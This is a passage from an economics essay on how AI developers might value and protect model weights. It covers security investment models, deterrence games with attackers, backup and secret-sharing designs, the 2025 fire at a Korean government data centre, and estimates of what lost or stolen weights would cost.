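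The directors must not count the same harm twice. If they arrived at $6.93 billion partly because they would hate to see criminals use their model, some of the $10 billion is already in that figure. They should first value the loss as if nobody outside the company would suffer and then add the external harm.

A government can close the gap in several ways. It can make the developer pay for the harm, but a company with $10 billion cannot pay for $50 billion of damage. It can require particular defences, if it knows which ones are worth their cost. It can also subsidise protection. At a budget of $241 million, the last dollar saves the developer 41 cents, so the government would have to cover the other 59 cents. If it paid this share only on spending above $136 million, the subsidy would cost about $62 million and save outsiders $97 million.

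### When the risk changes

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the owner makes one decision about a fixed risk. In practice, the risk depends on the available technology, how the owner uses the asset and recent events.

Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard (2021), in *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies*, extend the model to several periods. They argue that a much better way of detecting intruders would lower the best level of spending, since the owner could get the same protection for less. In the running example, with a $5 billion loss, making each dollar four times as effective (raising α from 0.02 to 0.08) lowers the best budget from $108 million to $67 million and halves the remaining risk to 1.6%. But better tools reduce spending only if the owner's existing tools are already fairly good. If α starts at 0.002, no spending is worthwhile, and a fourfold improvement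 raises the best budget from nothing to $125 million.

The owner's own choices also affect the risk. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security at the same time. Wider use makes a breach more likely and more damaging. More capable AI is more productive, but Choi assumes that companies also give it access to more data and systems, so a breach does more harm. If the company chooses its security spending optimally, its best level of AI use is

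θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

where θ is the AI's capability, μ is how ready the company is to benefit from it, and λ is the severity of a breach. The formula applies when λθ is at least 1 and the result is positive. With μ at 5 and λ at 4, raising capability from 1 to 4 lowers the best level of use from 3 to 2, while security spending doubles from 3 to 6. At a capability of 9, use is back to 3 and security spending has reached 15.

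The effect disappears if the company can avoid giving a more capable system more access than the old one had. Limiting access may then be a better investment than spending more on defences. An AI developer faces a similar choice when it decides how many of its staff and internal AI agents can access the weights.

Attacks also tend to come in bursts, for instance after criminals discover a new flaw in widely used software. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, represent this with a Hawkes process, in which each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. The organisation in their model expects 27 attacks a year in quiet times. Each attack adds 9 to that annual rate, and the increase fades within weeks, so the organisation averages about 60 attacks a year. Without extra investment, 65%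 of attacks succeed, and each successful attack costs $10,000 on average. The organisation can change its spending at any moment, but its defences lose value at a rate of 20% a year.

With the best policy, the organisation spends more after a run of attacks and less as the danger fades, and expected losses over the year fall from $395,000 to $142,000. Callegaro and colleagues find that this policy yields up to 15% more net benefit than the best constant rate of spending. The advantage is largest for organisations with weak defences and drops to 2.6% for one that starts with strong defences.

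Very little of that gain comes from reacting to bursts of attacks. An organisation that ignores clustering, but plans its spending for the year using the correct average number of attacks, does less than 1% worse than the best policy. So most of the 15% must come from changing the rate of spending over the year, mainly by building up defences early. Getting the average wrong makes a bigger difference. If an organisation starts with no added defences, the best policy does 8% to 11% better than planning for 27 attacks a year instead of about 60.

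These results concern many small losses that add up, whereas a thief needs to copy a set of weights only once. If successful break-ins happen 0.1 times a year on average but tend to come in pairs, the chance of at least one in a given year is closer to 5% than 10%. Clustering therefore lowers the risk of a first theft at any given average rate. It also makes a failed attack a useful warning, because the developer can restrict access to the weights for a few weeks while the danger is high.

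### When the attacker responds

The models above assume that attacks happen regardless of how well the owner protects the asset. But a thief chooses whether to attack, and may decide that a well-defended target isn't worth the effort. How much the owner should spend then depends on what the asset is worth to the thief.

Ebel and Mitra adapt a model of weapons deployment that researchers at RAND first studied around 1951. The owner moves first by choosing its defences, which determine the probability *s* that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker then decides how many attempts to make. Each costs *c*, and the attacker gains *G* if at least one succeeds. The expected profit from *y* attempts is

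*G* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*y*) − *cy*

If *s* is low enough, even the first attempt is not worth its cost. The attacker gives up when *s* is at or below

1 − e^(−*c*/*G*)

This is close to *c*/*G* when the prize is much larger than the cost of an attempt. If an attempt costs $10,000 and the prize is $1 million, the owner must bring the chance of success down to about 1%. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach this point the "price of deterrence".

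In one example, an owner would lose $100,000 in a breach. Each attempt costs the attacker $10,000 and has a 50% chance of success before the owner adds protection. That chance falls with spending according to Gordon and Loeb's second family of breach functions, with α at 0.0001 per dollar. Under the Gordon-Loeb model, the optimal spending is $17,900 regardless of who the attacker is. If the attacker can respond to the owner's spending, the optimal amount depends on how much a successful breach is worth to the attacker.

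| Attacker's gain | Chance of success at which the attacker gives up | Owner's best spending |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 39% | $3,500 |
| $100,000 | 9.5% | $23,900 |
| $1 million | 1.0% | $56,500 |
| $100 million | 0.01% | Nothing |

In the last row, deterrence would cost $123,000, which is more than the owner stands to lose, so the owner does best to accept an almost certain breach.

Partial protection often does badly in this model because it can lead the attacker to make more attempts. With no extra protection, the attacker who would gain $100,000 makes 2.8 attempts on average and succeeds 86% of the time. If the owner spends $10,700, each attempt has only a 24% chance of success, but the attacker makes 3.7 attempts and still succeeds 63% of the time. Spending another $13,200 ends the attacks.

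The best budget can therefore change abruptly. Ebel and Mitra sort the owner's decisions into "all in", meaning full deterrence, "some" and "none". In one of their examples, the attacker's gain and the owner's loss are both $100,000, and the owner switches from "all in" to "none" when the attack's initial chance of success reaches about 80%. The owner should spend almost $94,000 just below that point and nothing just above it. Under the Gordon-Loeb model, the owner would spend about $26,000 in both cases.

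An owner close to the switching point gains almost nothing by spending this much on deterrence instead of giving up. The sharp jump also depends on the strong assumptions that the attacker can keep trying at the same cost and that neither side learns anything from a failed attempt. A real defender who notices the first attempt can often block the second, which makes partial protection more useful than these assumptions imply.

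### What the asset is worth to a thief

An asset can be worth much more to its owner than to a thief, or much less. Family photographs may be priceless to their owner, but few thieves would want them except to demand a ransom, and their gain would then depend on bargaining with the owner. A developer might care little about an old model that a criminal group would find very useful. Owners who consider only their own valuation will overestimate how much protection the photographs need against theft and underestimate how attractive the old model is to thieves.

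An owner can sometimes reduce the thief's gain instead of strengthening the defences. For instance, a developer could encrypt its weights so that they run only on its own machines. The thief could still take the file but would find it harder to use. In the table, lowering the gain from $1 million to $100,000 lowers the best budget by $32,600, so the owner should be willing to pay up to that much for the reduction.

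The attacker's decision depends only on the ratio of *c* to *G*, so making attacks ten times cheaper has the same effect as making the attacker's gain ten times larger. Against the attacker who would gain $100,000, the owner's best budget would rise from $23,900 to $56,500, even though the asset's value had not changed. AI may already be lowering the cost of attacks. Choi cites an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the attackers used the company's coding agent to automate major stages of their work.

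Deterrence also depends on what the attacker believes, so defences that a developer keeps completely secret cannot discourage an attack, though they can still stop one. A developer also has a reason to exaggerate its defences, and Ebel and Mitra note that either side might spread false estimates of the gain or loss to push the other into a bad decision.

If a thief who gives up on one developer attacks another instead, part of the first developer's benefit from protection comes at the second's expense. This makes it less clear that developers spend too little on protection, because they might spend too much on looking safer than their rivals. They would still spend too little on measures that make theft less profitable everywhere, such as sharing information about attackers.

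### Finding flaws and repairing them

A developer can also discourage attackers by shortening successful attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) includes this effect in a model of an AI system with an undiscovered flaw. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a choice and the other reacts. Here the defender first decides how much to invest in finding flaws and in repairing the system after an attack. The attacker sees these investments and chooses how hard to search for the flaw.

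The two sides then race to find the flaw. The defender finds flaws at a rate *m*, and the attacker finds them at a rate *ra*, where *a* is the attacker's effort and *r* is how productive that effort is. The attacker wins with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) and then has access until the defender repairs the system, which takes 1/μ on average if the repair rate is μ. If the attacker gains *g* for each unit of time with access and pays *c* for each unit of effort, the expected profit is

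(*g*/μ) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*

The first small amount of effort brings in *gr*/(*m*μ) per unit and costs *c* per unit. Later effort brings in less, so the attacker will not search at all if

*m* × μ ≥ *gr*/*c*

Doubling the speed of repair therefore deters attackers as much as doubling the speed of discovery does, so the defender can choose whichever mix of the two is cheapest.

Majumdar and Chavan illustrate the model with made-up numbers. Both rates start at 1, the threshold *gr*/*c* is 4, and the defender loses 8 for each unit of time that the attacker has access. Without further investment, the attacker wins half the races and the expected loss is 4. The defender could deter attacks by raising both rates to 2 or either one to 4.

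Whether the defender should deter attacks depends on the price. Suppose raising the discovery rate by one unit costs 1.5 and raising the repair rate by one unit costs 2. The cheapest way to deter attacks then costs 3.43, which is better than doing nothing. But a small improvement in discovery and a larger one in repair would bring the defender's total cost, including the remaining expected loss, down to 3.03. The attacker would then win a third of the races and keep access for less time.

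Full deterrence is the best choice if a unit of discovery costs no more than

*Lc* / (2*gr*)

where *L* is the defender's loss per unit of time, or if repair is cheap enough. With these numbers, the limit is 1 for discovery and 0.25 for repair. The formula contains both sides' valuations. If the asset becomes twice as valuable to the defender, deterrence is worth buying at twice the price. If it becomes twice as valuable to the attacker as well, the limit returns to where it started.

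When an attacker copies model weights, the repair rate μ should be read as the rate at which the stolen copy goes out of date, because closing the flaw ends the attacker's access to the system but does not recall the copy. If the copy stays useful for four times as long as an ordinary repair takes, μ is fixed at 0.25, and the developer has to raise the discovery rate to 16 instead of 4 to deter the theft. The highest price worth paying for each unit of discovery is still 1, because the harm also lasts four times as long. The developer may therefore need a much larger budget against copying, and should spend nearly all of it on preventing the first successful theft. Faster repair is more valuable against sabotage, where the damage can stop once the developer has restored a clean copy.

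## Copies, backups and the risk of theft

A developer can restore a clean copy of a digital asset only if it has kept one. Spare copies also protect against destruction, so a digital asset is irreplaceable only while few copies exist.

Backups increase the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy and every backup is another place to steal it from. Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina (2007), in *Beyond Just Data Privacy*, describe two extremes. One system deletes all the data it receives, so nobody can steal them. The other copies the data to many sites on the internet, which makes them very hard to lose but much easier to steal.

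### How many copies to keep

Let *q* now be the chance that a fire, fault or mistake destroys a given copy in the coming year, and *r* the chance that a thief copies it. If what happens to one copy has no bearing on the others, an owner with *n* copies faces these risks:

Chance of destruction = *q*^*n*

Chance of theft = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

Each extra copy makes the owner less likely to lose the asset, since every copy would have to be lost, but it also gives thieves another chance to steal it. If each of *n* copies independently has probability *r* of being stolen, the asset stays secret with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*.

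Suppose *q* is 5%, *r* is 1%, destruction would cost the owner $2 billion and theft would cost $1 billion.

| Copies | Chance of destruction | Chance of theft | Expected loss | Expected loss if theft costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | $110 million | $200 million |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.99% | $24.9 million | $204 million |
| 3 | 0.01% | 2.97% | $30.0 million | $297 million |

If theft would cost the owner $1 billion, a second copy is well worth making. A third would increase the total expected loss, because it lowers the expected loss from destruction by $4.75 million but raises the expected loss from theft by $9.8 million. If theft would cost $10 billion, a single copy is best.

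With *D* as the loss from destruction and *T* as the loss from theft, an owner who has *n* copies should make another if

*q*^*n* × (1 − *q*) × *D* > *r* × (1 − *r*)^*n* × *T*

In the example, the second copy is worth making if theft would cost less than about $9.6 billion, and the third only if it would cost less than about $485 million.

An owner with a backup can also spend less on fire protection at each site, but not less on preventing theft. With one copy, cutting the chance of destruction by one percentage point is worth $20 million. With two, the same cut for one of them is worth only $1 million, because the other would probably survive. But cutting a copy's chance of theft by one point is worth about $10 million in both cases.

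### Splitting an asset into shares

Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina, who worked at Stanford University, describe storage systems as combinations of two operations. "Copy" makes several copies, any one of which is enough. "Split" divides the data into shares, all of which are needed to restore it. Encryption is a familiar way to split a file, since the encrypted file and its key are each useless alone. Unlike copying, splitting makes theft less likely and loss more likely. With two shares in the example, a thief must get both, which has a 0.01% chance, but the owner loses the asset if either is lost, which has a 9.75% chance.

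Both operations are special cases of secret sharing, in which any *k* of *n* shares restore the data. Adi Shamir published the classic method in 1979. For three shares, any two of which are enough, the owner writes the secret as a number and draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that height. Each share is one point on the line. Two points fix the line and so reveal the secret, but lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that one share gives no hint at all.)

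The owner now loses the asset only if at least two of the three shares go:

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 0.73%

The same formula with *r* in place of *q* gives a 0.03% chance of theft. Both risks are far below those of a single copy, and the expected loss falls to $14.8 million.

In Shamir's secret sharing, each share is as large as the original file, so three shares of a five-terabyte file take up 15 terabytes. Encrypting the file with a 128-bit key adds almost nothing to its size, although the file is then only as safe as the encryption. The owner can store the encrypted file in many places and concentrate on protecting the key.

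Losing the key to an encrypted file is as bad as losing the file. In one of Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina's examples, the owner encrypts two copies of the data with the same key and stores the copies and the key in three separate places. Each item has a 25% chance of being stolen and a 25% chance of being destroyed. Compared with keeping a single unencrypted copy, this lowers the chance that a thief can read the data from 25% to 11%, but raises the chance of losing the data from 25% to 30%. Storing a second copy of the key in a fourth place would lower the chance of loss to 12% but raise the chance that a thief can read the data to 19%.

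Levitin, Hausken and colleagues (2012), in *Data survivability vs. security in information systems*, study arrangements of this kind, in which the owner divides the information into blocks and makes several copies of each. More blocks make theft harder, because a thief needs all of them. The information becomes useless if every copy of any one block is destroyed, so extra copies protect against destruction. Both take up storage, which costs money. They search for designs that the owner cannot improve in survivability, security or cost without making one of the others worse. Their search method is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best designs found so far.

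Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina instead set a ceiling on the chance of theft and a limit on the number of storage places, and look for the design with the lowest chance of loss. By moving the ceiling, they trace a curve that shows how much safety from destruction the owner gains by accepting a little more risk of theft. Neither method picks a single best design without further information from the owner. An owner who has put a value on both losses can choose by comparing expected losses:

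| Design | Chance of destruction | Chance of theft | Expected loss | Expected loss if theft costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shares, both needed | 9.75% | 0.01% | $195 million | $196 million |
| Three shares, any two needed | 0.73% | 0.03% | $14.8 million | $17.5 million |
| Two blocks, two copies of each | 0.50% | 0.04% | $10.4 million | $13.9 million |
| Four shares, any two needed | 0.05% | 0.06% | $1.6 million | $6.9 million |
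| Five shares, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.001% | $2.3 million | $2.4 million |

Four shares are best if theft costs $1 billion, and five are best if it costs $10 billion. Every design except the first does better than any number of plain copies.

### Weights in use

Shares protect an asset only while nobody is using it. Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina point out that if a database's owner encrypts it as a whole, the system must reconstruct all of it before answering any query. Encrypting each row separately avoids this but reveals more to a thief. That compromise may suit training data, since a researcher often needs only some of the records, but it does not suit model weights. A model uses a large part of its weights to produce each token, and all of them over many requests. Every group of machines that serves customers therefore needs a complete, readable set of weights in memory.

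Suppose a developer runs its model on ten such groups, each with a 1% chance of theft. The chance that a thief copies the weights from at least one group is 9.6%, and splitting the backups doesn't reduce it. Storing a backup as a plain eleventh copy would add 0.9 percentage points to the risk of theft, while splitting it into three shares would add less than 0.03.

The developer still needs a backup in addition to the ten running copies, because the same administrators control all ten groups and one mistaken command could erase every copy. With *q* at 5%, the formula gives a chance of about one in ten trillion that the developer will lose all ten in a year, but this is too low because the formula treats the losses as independent.

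### When copies fail together

The formulas multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the copies fail independently. Suppose that one percentage point of the 5% comes from events that destroy every copy at once, such as a fire in a building that houses them all. The chance that two copies are both destroyed is then 1.16% instead of 0.25%, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 1%. This raises the expected loss with two copies from $24.9 million to $43.1 million. Moving the second copy to a place that such events cannot reach is therefore worth up to $18 million a year. Adding a third copy in the same building would increase the expected loss.

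A weakness common to all sites makes theft less likely for plain copies but more likely for shares, compared with sites whose risks are independent. Suppose half of each site's 1% chance of theft comes from such a weakness. With two plain copies, the chance of theft falls from 1.99% to 1.50%, because a thief who uses the weakness to take both gains nothing from the second. With three shares, it rises from 0.03% to 0.51%, because the same weakness exposes all the shares. An owner who keeps three shares with one cloud company, under one administrator's password, has much less protection than the formula implies.

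Altman and Landau (2024), in *Selecting Efficient and Reliable Preservation Strategies*, simulated how libraries lose digital documents. Their model includes small disk errors, temporary faults such as failed air conditioning, the failure of whole servers, and shocks such as wars and recessions that can remove up to three servers at once. They assume that servers fail independently apart from these shocks, and say that if two servers rely on the same outside storage provider, the modeller should add a shock to represent that shared dependence.

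A library with a single copy is very likely to lose some documents within a decade, even on highly reliable disks. Altman and Landau found that no reasonable number of copies prevents significant losses over a long period if nobody checks them. Many failures are silent, so an owner who believes there are five good copies may have two. Checking the copies often enough and promptly replacing damaged ones protected the collection even against major shocks.

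Checking copies is especially useful for a secret asset because it makes destruction less likely without giving thieves another target. If each copy has a 5% chance of failing in a year, it has about a 0.43% chance of failing in any given month. If the owner checks two independent copies every month and replaces a failed one at once, the asset is lost only if both fail in the same month. The chance of that happening in a year is about 0.02%, compared with 0.25% without checks. Adding a third copy instead of checking would reduce the chance of loss to about 0.01%, but would raise the chance of theft by almost a percentage point.

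### The fire at South Korea's government data centre

On 26 September 2025, a battery caught fire at a data centre in Daejeon run by the National Information Resources Service. The fire burnt out one server room, which held 96 government systems. According to 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a reform plan by a government committee on AI, all 709 government systems at the centre stopped, and full recovery took 95 days.

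G-Drive, where officials stored their working files, was among them. The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* reports that 858 terabytes belonging to 125,000 users disappeared. The Ministry of Personnel Management suffered badly because it reportedly kept all its work on G-Drive instead of on office computers. The government believed that final reports had survived, since officials also filed documents for approval in another system. The lost files were therefore probably mostly drafts, notes and reference material.

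An official said that G-Drive, unlike other systems, had no backup because it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage". State auditors later found that the same reasoning had led to a second permanent loss, according to *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공* (김, 2026). The centre had left both G-Drive and the fire agency's "big data" out of its backups because they were large and unstructured, meaning not organised like a database.

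Size alone was a weak reason not to copy G-Drive. At $25 per terabyte a month, the price assumed earlier for storing a retired model, a second copy would have cost about $257,000 a year, or $2 per user. If the chance of losing the original was 1% a year, the copy was worth buying as long as the loss would cost the average user more than about $206, which might be the value of a day's work. Secure government storage may cost several times as much, but users who lost years of files may well have lost more than a day's work.

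The auditors found that 237 of the 709 systems kept the original and the backup in the same server room, where a single fire could destroy both. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* reported that 95 of the 96 systems in the burnt room had backups, but any backups kept in that room would have been exposed to the same fire. Only 54 of the 709 had a disaster recovery system, which restores service from another site, and the centre used just seven of these after the fire. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) adds that none of the 96 had a standby server elsewhere.

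Bizhankook reports that the government had finished building a backup centre in Gongju in May 2023 but postponed its opening while it changed the plans. The finance ministry later cut the centre's requested budget for 2026 from 7.4 billion won to 4.3 billion. Opening the centre on time might not have saved G-Drive, which the Daejeon centre had chosen not to back up.

Secrecy also added to the danger by keeping out fire inspectors. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that an official had refused a fire safety inspection because the server rooms were a security zone. The refusal may have slightly reduced the risk of a leak, but it removed a chance to find fire hazards. Work meant to improve safety caused the fire. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) explains that the centre was moving its batteries to the basement, away from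 the servers, after a fire at another data centre in 2022. Unregistered subcontractors did the work without fully cutting the power.

The centre put the damage at 59.7 billion won by market value, or 107 billion by replacement cost. An analysis commissioned by the auditors put it at 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million. 김 reports that 249.4 billion of this was indirect and intangible harm, including lost work data, officials' lost productivity and the public's wasted time. Replacement cost therefore left out more than two thirds of the total, although much of the difference comes from the long interruption rather than the files nobody could restore.

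The reform plan sorts systems by how much harm an interruption would do. The most important will run at two sites at once, while the least important will only have backups stored elsewhere. For 2026, the plan sets aside 212 billion won for 13 systems that will run at two sites, or about 16 billion won each. Another 121 systems will have their data replicated at a second site for less than 0.8 billion won each.

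The plan requires separate backups even for a system that runs at two sites. This is sensible, because a mistaken deletion at one site can spread to the other within seconds but won't affect a disconnected backup. The plan also moves sensitive and public data to private cloud companies but keeps classified data in government and public data centres, so there will be fewer places to keep a second copy of the most secret files.

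## What model weights are worth to their developer

To decide how many copies of its weights to keep, a developer needs to know how much it would lose if they were destroyed and how much it would lose if they were stolen. It can estimate both losses from its own accounts and from how quickly its rivals catch up. If the developer is risk-neutral, the ransom, the protection value and the compensation all equal the profit at stake. That profit does not include any harm to the public from stolen weights.

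### Repeating the training run

Suppose the developer loses every copy of its best model's weights. Repeating the final training run, the one that produced them, would cost $500 million and take four months. In each of those months the developer would earn $200 million less than it would have with the model, because customers get an older one or go elsewhere. These numbers are invented, but they show how the loss adds up:

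500 + 4 × 200 = $1.3 billion

The cost of a model's final training run leaves out the research that came before it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final runs of all the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training examples that a model writes), basic research and other work. Final runs were also a minority of this spending at two Chinese companies, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

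A developer that loses its weights but still has its code, data and results knows which settings work and does not have to repeat the experiments that failed, so it should count only the cost of the work it would have to redo. That includes generating the synthetic data if they were lost with the weights, and much of the research if the know-how was lost too.

Past spending is also a poor guide to what the weights will earn. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5, and made a gross profit of about $2 billion in the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model. If OpenAI had lost the weights on the day of release, it would have lost some of that $2 billion, but it had already spent the $5 billion.

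The cost of a single training run is hard to estimate from outside the company. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The most expensive run among them cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, so costs have roughly doubled each year. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a growth rate of 3.5 times a year, which would have multiplied costs more than sixtyfold over the same period. Growth may have slowed, or the estimates may miss some of the most expensive recent runs, since they cover only some models. A newer model may also cost less to retrain than its predecessor. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5's final run needed less computing than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's total spending on research computing rose.

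For the largest developers, $500 million is no longer a large expense. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a rate of $500 million in less than five days. Finding available chips may be harder than finding the money. If the developer has to take chips away from other research, the cost of the rerun is the value of that research. But the chips that served the lost model are now idle and could do some of the retraining, and counting their cost twice would overstate the loss.

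### The cost of the delay

A new run might take three months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The developer would then have to test the new weights before releasing them, so four months in total seems reasonable.

The profit a developer would lose each month without sales depends on which costs would also stop. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion while GPT-5 was its leading model and spent about $4 billion on the computing needed to serve users. This leaves a gross profit of about $500 million a month. Almost nothing remained after salaries, marketing and administration. But a developer would keep paying its staff during a four-month gap in sales, so gross profit is the better measure of what it would lose.

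Two adjustments lower the $500 million figure. It covers everything OpenAI sold, including older models that the company would still have had if it lost GPT-5. OpenAI also reportedly pays Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the rate. If that rate is right, OpenAI's share of the gross profit was about $200 million a month, and Microsoft would have borne the rest of the loss.

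Some losses continue after the new weights are ready. Customers who moved to a rival during the gap may not come back, and the retrained model will face stronger competition than the original did. A developer that expects either should add the lost profit to the $1.3 billion.

### What exclusivity is worth

Theft by copying costs the developer its exclusivity, the extra profit from offering something that its rivals can't. Suppose this extra profit is $200 million a month when the model comes out, and fades evenly to nothing over six months as rivals catch up. (These figures are also invented.) The average is $100 million a month, so exclusivity is worth

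½ × 6 × 200 = $600 million

The developer would lose the full $600 million only if the theft ended its lead on the first day, for instance if the thief published the weights. If the thief needed a month to start selling the model, the developer would keep the first month's extra profit and lose $417 million. If a rival stole the weights, studied the model in secret and caught up in three months instead of six, the developer would lose $300 million.

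Open-weight models, which anyone can download, suggest roughly how long exclusivity lasts. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The lag seems to be longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute found a gap of four to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. The secret tests are probably the better guide to what customers would notice, because developers can't tune their models to them.

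Epoch AI's estimates measure how long ago the best closed models were as good as today's open ones, but a developer needs to know how long open models will take to match the model it has just released. In May, the gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and the best models overall have been gaining 14 points a year. If open models improve at that rate, they will need almost seven months, rather than four, to close the gap.

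Closed rivals can end a lead sooner. Sevilla and colleagues think Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the model underlying GPT-5 within three months. But a market with three or four sellers can still be profitable, and a free copy threatens that profit too. Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, warns that open competitors shorten how long an expensive model can sell at premium prices. If the weights were published, the developer could therefore lose money even after one or two closed rivals had caught up, whereas one more closed rival might make little difference.

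### How fast the value falls

Prices offer another way to estimate how long a lead lasts. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition removes it.

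If the developer's extra profit started at $200 million a month and shrank by 66% a quarter, it would total $556 million, close to the $600 million in the example. If it shrank by 47% a quarter, it would total $945 million. This is only a rough check, since prices also fall because models become cheaper to run, and that part of the fall does not reduce profit. Other estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found costs fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.23 a year on another.

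The loss from destruction declines differently. Suppose the model will earn its $200 million a month for a year before a successor replaces it. If the weights are destroyed, the developer can choose not to repeat the training run and lose the remaining profit instead, so the loss never exceeds that profit.

| Months since release | Loss if destroyed | Loss if copied and published |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.3 billion | $600 million |
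| 2 | $1.3 billion | $267 million |
| 4 | $1.3 billion | $67 million |
| 6 | $1.2 billion | Nothing |
| 9 | $600 million | Nothing |
| 12 | Nothing | Nothing |

The $1.3 billion figure applies only while the model has at least six and a half months left in which to earn money. With less time left, a new training run would cost more than the profit it could recover.

Few recent models have had that long. According to Epoch AI's list of release dates, OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with four versions in between, an average of one release every 52 days. Anthropic released a new version of Claude Opus every 82 days between May 2025 and April 2026. A model that earned $200 million a month for only 82 days would bring in about $540 million, and its developer should not spend $500 million and four months replacing it.

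A new version often starts from the same base weights as the last one, with some further training, so the value of the base weights includes the profit from every version built on them. If the developer loses one version but still has the base weights, the loss may be cheap to repair, because the developer only has to repeat the last stages of training.

A rerun also doesn't have to reproduce the old model exactly. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, an equally good model would cost $250 million after six months instead of $500 million. In the table, retraining would then be worthwhile at six months, and the loss from destruction would be $1.05 billion instead of $1.2 billion.

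### What a thief would gain

In an August 2024 interview, Sella Nevo of RAND said that stealing a model's weights saves the thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that running the model afterwards costs a negligible amount (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

Ord argues that the second part may stop being true. Models often give better answers when they do more computing on each question, which is known as scaling inference. Suppose developers stopped making training runs larger and instead had their models do 100 times as much computing per question. Stolen weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a model of the old size, and that cost is falling. The thief would still have to pay for the extra computing, which would be most of the total cost for anyone using the model on a large scale.

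Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, similarly concludes that thieves who want to sell access to a stolen model could not match the developer's prices, because they would lack its chips and economies of scale. Banerjee expects that even if they stole an unreleased model, the developer would release its best model and undercut them.

Both arguments fit into one formula. Let *B* be the benefit the thief gets from using the model, *x* the cost of running it, *P* the price of buying the same use from the developer, and *F* the cost of developing an equally good model. The thief's gain, *G*, is the smallest of

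*B* − *x*, *P* − *x* and *F*

The thief can't gain more than the use is worth or save more than the cheapest alternative would have cost. If the developer will not sell that use at any price, *P* drops out of the formula. The table applies the formula to three thieves, again with invented numbers.

| Thief | *B* | *x* | *P* | *F* | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company that resells a released model | $100 million | $105 million | $100 million | $500 million | Nothing |
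| Criminals who want a released model without its safeguards | $20 million | $1 million | Not for sale | $500 million | $19 million |
| A state laboratory that wants an unreleased model for research | $2 billion | $300 million | Not for sale | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

A thief who resells access to the model loses money, for the reason Banerjee gives. With a gross margin of 30%, the developer spends $70 million on computing for every $100 million of sales. A thief whose computing costs 50% more spends $105 million for the same sales.

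The laboratory's case shows why an unreleased model can be worth more to a thief than a released one. Anyone can rent a released model, so stealing it mainly avoids paying the developer's profit margin or following the developer's rules, whereas nobody can rent an unreleased model. If the laboratory could not develop an equally good model in time at any cost, *F* would also drop out of the calculation and the laboratory's gain would rise to $1.7 billion.

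Running costs matter much more to some thieves than to others. If *x* rose tenfold, the laboratory would gain nothing, because it would have to spend $3 billion for $2 billion of benefit. The criminals would still gain $10 million, since they need relatively few answers. Ord's argument is therefore strongest for thieves who want to use the model as heavily as its owner does.

Developers are still scaling up training, contrary to Ord's scenario. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements have come increasingly from later stages of training and from computing at the time of use, but that more computing in the first stage still helps. Ord also considers a case where developers use long, expensive reasoning to produce training data for the next model, which can then reach good answers with less computing per question. A thief who took that model's weights would get the benefit of the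 reasoning without paying for it.

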